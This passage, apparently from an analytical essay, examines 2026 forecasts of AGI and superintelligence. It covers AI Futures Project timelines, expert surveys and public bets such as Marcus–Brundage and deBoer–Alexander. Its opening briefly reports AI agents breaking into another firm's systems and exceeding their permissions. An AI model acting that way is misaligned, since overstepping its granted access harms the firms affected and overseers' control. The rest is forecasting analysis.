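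The companies' pauses are also evidence of sincerity, since idle computers and a cancelled release cost money. But a company that has just broken into another firm's systems has legal and commercial reasons to be seen to stop, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving its predecessor. The pauses suggest that executives take the danger from their current agents seriously. They are weak evidence about superintelligence, because an agent far below that level can also exceed its permissions.

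O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is who benefits when people believe that AGI is coming, not whether it is coming. Both questions matter to someone deciding what to do about AI. The companies' interest in the claim is a good reason to disregard their word for it, but that interest doesn't make the claim less likely than the tests and records suggest.

The ITWeb columnist compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies that misled the public. Those companies minimized the dangers of their products, whereas AI executives often play up the dangers of AI. The comparison works better as a warning about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it.

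Researchers have tested part of the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured brief effects on the public, so attention to one danger could still crowd out another among legislators, who have limited time.

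In American politics, the two kinds of concern have so far tended to appear together. After Wang's post in November, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development and a national moratorium on new data centres. In the same statement, Common Dreams reported, he attacked the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs". In September he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. If executives talk about superintelligence to win friendly regulation, these proposals are not what they wanted, although the bill may not become law.

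A ban on superintelligence is urgent only if somebody might build it soon. But the events of 2026 would justify the independent testing and compulsory incident reporting that the ITWeb columnist wants, even if superintelligence were impossible.

People can also believe the warning but distrust the person who gives it. William Fithian, the statistician who found flaws in the time-horizon scale, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate an agreement that includes China. He also wants the public to stop taking its cues from the AI industry.

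## Forecasts and wagers

In November 2026 several well-known AI forecasters moved their dates forward to 2027, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Because 2027 is so close, these forecasts are easier to test than most claims about superintelligence. But the forecasters are predicting different events, and only some of those events amount to superintelligence.

### What forecasters expect in 2027

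The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, with reported individual medians from May to November. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Such AI would be close to superintelligence, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

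Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Mother Jones reported that Paul Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Either could happen without superintelligence. Mother Jones found that even the people who fear such disasters most usually think they are a few years away, not a few months. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though that isn't necessarily her own forecast.

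It may be hard to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher exists yet, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it never faces. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question in a survey, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team to keep the agents. Repeating the survey would at least show whether that figure is approaching 100%.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated pointed to late 2027. The project's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding.

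These methods are not independent, because the full model takes METR's estimate as given. METR itself also distrusts what staff say about their productivity. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4%, so someone who trusted the model should have suspected the measurement too. If METR would report an acceleration this large 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, its report would raise a prior probability of 4% to only 25%. The forecasters reasonably concluded that their model was also at fault, but they have not settled on what was wrong with it.

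### Longer forecasts and what they mean by AGI

Other groups give much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. To qualify as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

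Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed by then. If one person held these median beliefs, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their median date without the assumption about 2100 would be later than 2050.

In July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions, so a language model could do all office work without meeting its criteria.

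AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 50% by 2047. For every occupation, they put it at 50% only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, and the 69-year gap evidently comes from the wording of the question.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, uses an easier standard. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

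| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including a robot's work | October 2032 |
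| Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain much of the gap between the two Metaculus dates, and wording explains the gap between AI Impacts' two answers. Neither explains why the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are more than 20 years apart. The project thinks AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks might well exist by the end of 2027. Apart from the few exceptions that "virtually" allows, that is at least as demanding as the institute's definition, which is AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation. The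 institute's experts answered before the METR report and the Riemann proof, which may account for some of the difference, but mostly the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Neither group is a random sample. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join a project that forecasts it, and only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey.

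### Forecasts that were too slow

Most wrong forecasts of AI benchmark results have underestimated progress. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

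Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar forecast in 2022, betting that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the list included a score of 80% on a set of competition programming problems, an Olympiad gold medal, a robot that reliably washes dishes and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One of them later wrote that they would very probably lose because "my AI timelines were simply too long". He added that extending past trends would have predicted this.

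Cotra extended the trend in January 2026 and still guessed too low, but her revised guess in March turned out to be well above METR's November figure. Forecasters who have just been too cautious can easily overcorrect, which is a reason to be careful with the forecast dates that changed after METR's report.

### Forecasts that were too early

Good wrote in the 1960s that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he had offered to bet against this and that an investor then raised the offer to $10 million. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so Musk's forecast is hard to defend on any ordinary reading.

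The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added later that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. The project acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR's trial showing a slowdown had not yet come out, and it thought the resulting grade was arguably too harsh.

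AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Whether the original scenario, *AI 2027*, looks early or late depends on the measure. By November the group thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam found real task lengths more than 100 times shorter than the scenario implied.

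The project also published a sequel, *AI 2040*. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, called a key premise of its economics plainly absurd and thought this might justify treating the whole scenario the same way. That goes too far, because a bad economic premise undermines only the parts of the scenario that depend on it. But any long scenario is less likely than any one of its steps. If ten steps each have a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

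### From benchmarks to society

Forecasters who expected fast progress on benchmarks deserve some trust about the next benchmark, but much less about jobs and growth, which also depend on how people use the technology. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports the AI sceptic's argument that American output and productivity are growing at close to their mid-1990s rates, even though the internet and the smartphone have changed daily life since then. Someone who correctly forecast both technologies in 1995 could therefore still have been badly wrong about the economy.

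Sceptics have also misjudged the economics. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), lists annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in 2025 or 2026 as one sign of a crash. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than ten times that. Remmelt had given himself about a one-in-four chance of winning, so one miss isn't damning, but the result shows that AI revenue could surprise people just as benchmark scores did.

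*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on unemployment. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice if it doesn't. At those stakes, Manheim comes out ahead on average only if the chance of unemployment averaging above 8% is more than one in three. The rate was 4.1% in June 2026, so it would have to roughly double.

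### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage covers a much wider range of abilities. They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024 and set them out in full in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, according to judges whom both accept. Marcus then donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

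At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning. But both men promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The judges have not yet ruled on any task, and Marcus counted at most two as done in the summer of 2026. The second column of this table is therefore an estimate based on the evidence available in December.

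| Task | Position in December 2026 | Would success point to superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear | No, most adults can |
| Answer questions about a new novel beyond its literal text | Probably close | No, most adults can |
| Write accurate biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Unclear, because the writing must be reliable | No |
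| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly, judging by the small games of ARC-AGI-3 | No, many people can |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear, for the same reason as biographies | No, good lawyers can |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a lay description | Doubtful, given how often agents fail at shorter jobs | Only with success in other fields |
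| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost alone | Not shown | It would match the best writers, not surpass them |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost alone | Not shown | The same |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost alone | Not shown, since a mathematician guided the Riemann proof | Yes, if it happened in many fields |
| Translate proofs from the literature into a form a program can check | Probably closest to done | No, it is a narrow skill |

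Brundage could win if AI completed the first six tasks, translated the proofs and completed one of the other three. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Eight successes would not establish superintelligence, however. Failure would be more informative about superintelligence, because a superintelligent system should manage all ten tasks.

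The judges may count a task that no system has attempted if they think it was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This prevents Brundage from losing just because nobody built a particular system, such as an AI film critic, but it also makes the result partly a matter of opinion. "Pulitzer-calibre" is especially hard to judge, since juries disagree about which good books deserve the prize.

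### Seventeen signs of a normal economy

DeBoer offered in February 2026 to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay basically normal for three years, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He wanted a bet that left less to opinion because terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", as Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy*.

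Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists deBoer's conditions. He would win only if all 17 were true on 14 February 2029.

| Subject | Conditions | What a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category down by half or more | Little by itself, because a pandemic can destroy jobs and a small occupation can collapse |
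| Growth | Real GDP from 30% below to 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | Growth above these limits would be the clearest sign of extremely capable AI |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 from 60% below to 225% above its starting level; inflation averaging −2% to 18% a year | Little, because crashes, booms and inflation have many causes |
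| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin of 2% to 35%; five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | Investors' hopes alone could concentrate share values |
| Knowledge work | Professional and business services employment down by at most 35%; developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45% together; real median pay in computing and mathematics down by at most 60%; graduates' pay advantage at least 30% | A fall in these jobs while output grew would be strong evidence of AI that replaces experts |
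| Inequality | Gini coefficient below 0.60; top 1% of earners below 35% of income; top 0.1% below 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean | Little about ability, because taxes and asset prices also matter |

Unemployment, growth and productivity were all well inside these limits in late 2026. The limits allow an extraordinary boom, since growth of 35% over three years is about 10.5% a year. One trader on Manifold gave this as the reason for refusing to bet. If growth stopped just short of the limit, deBoer would win even though events had supported Alexander's view.

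DeBoer could also lose the bet without any great change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has about two dozen major occupational groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and he didn't say which he meant. If each detailed occupation had a 0.1% chance of halving for ordinary reasons, independently of the others, the chance of at least one halving would be about 55%. With the same odds for each of the two dozen major groups, it would be about 2%.

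The economist Arnold Kling and the traders on Manifold, who use play money, each gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning in February. In April, the traders were least confident in the conditions on job categories (71%) and productivity (78%), and they put three others at 85% or 86%. If these five conditions were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 34%, before counting the other 12. The traders probably expect that a shock large enough to break one condition would break several.

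According to TBPN Digest, Alexander asked for ten years instead of three, and he and DeBoer had not settled the bet. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim. But Alexander separates the date when AI could do knowledge work from the date when it does. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs will exist by 2027, and a 25% chance that it will then be doing half of them in less than three years. If these chances are independent, the chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by the end of 2030 by that route is about 6%, which is consistent with preferring a ten-year bet.

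The delay also limits what a win for deBoer would show. Seventeen normal readings in 2029 would be good evidence that no superintelligence had been in wide use since 2026, but weak evidence that no company had finished building one the previous month.

### Bets that lose their value when someone wins

The philosopher William MacAskill and two others made a longer bet in August 2026 with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it gains on average if its chance of winning is above 20%. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a recovery from a deep recession would not count. Only humans count as people, whatever official statistics say by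 then. Growth that fast would be hard to explain without AI, although the economy also grew at about that rate during the Second World War.

The 20% figure is an imperfect measure of beliefs, because money is worth less to people who have become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners after such growth, someone betting only for the money would need to think the chance was above one in three to take the bet. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety and similar risks, so his own wealth is irrelevant, but the charity might also need the money less in a booming economy.

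The same problem is worst for a bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A doubter can get around this by paying first, for example by giving a pessimist $10,000 now and getting $20,000 back in two years if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, the pessimist gains on average only if the chance of extinction in those two years is above 50%. But someone who doesn't expect extinction might accept the same terms because they need cash, and the doubter has to trust that a person who does expect it will have kept enough money to pay.
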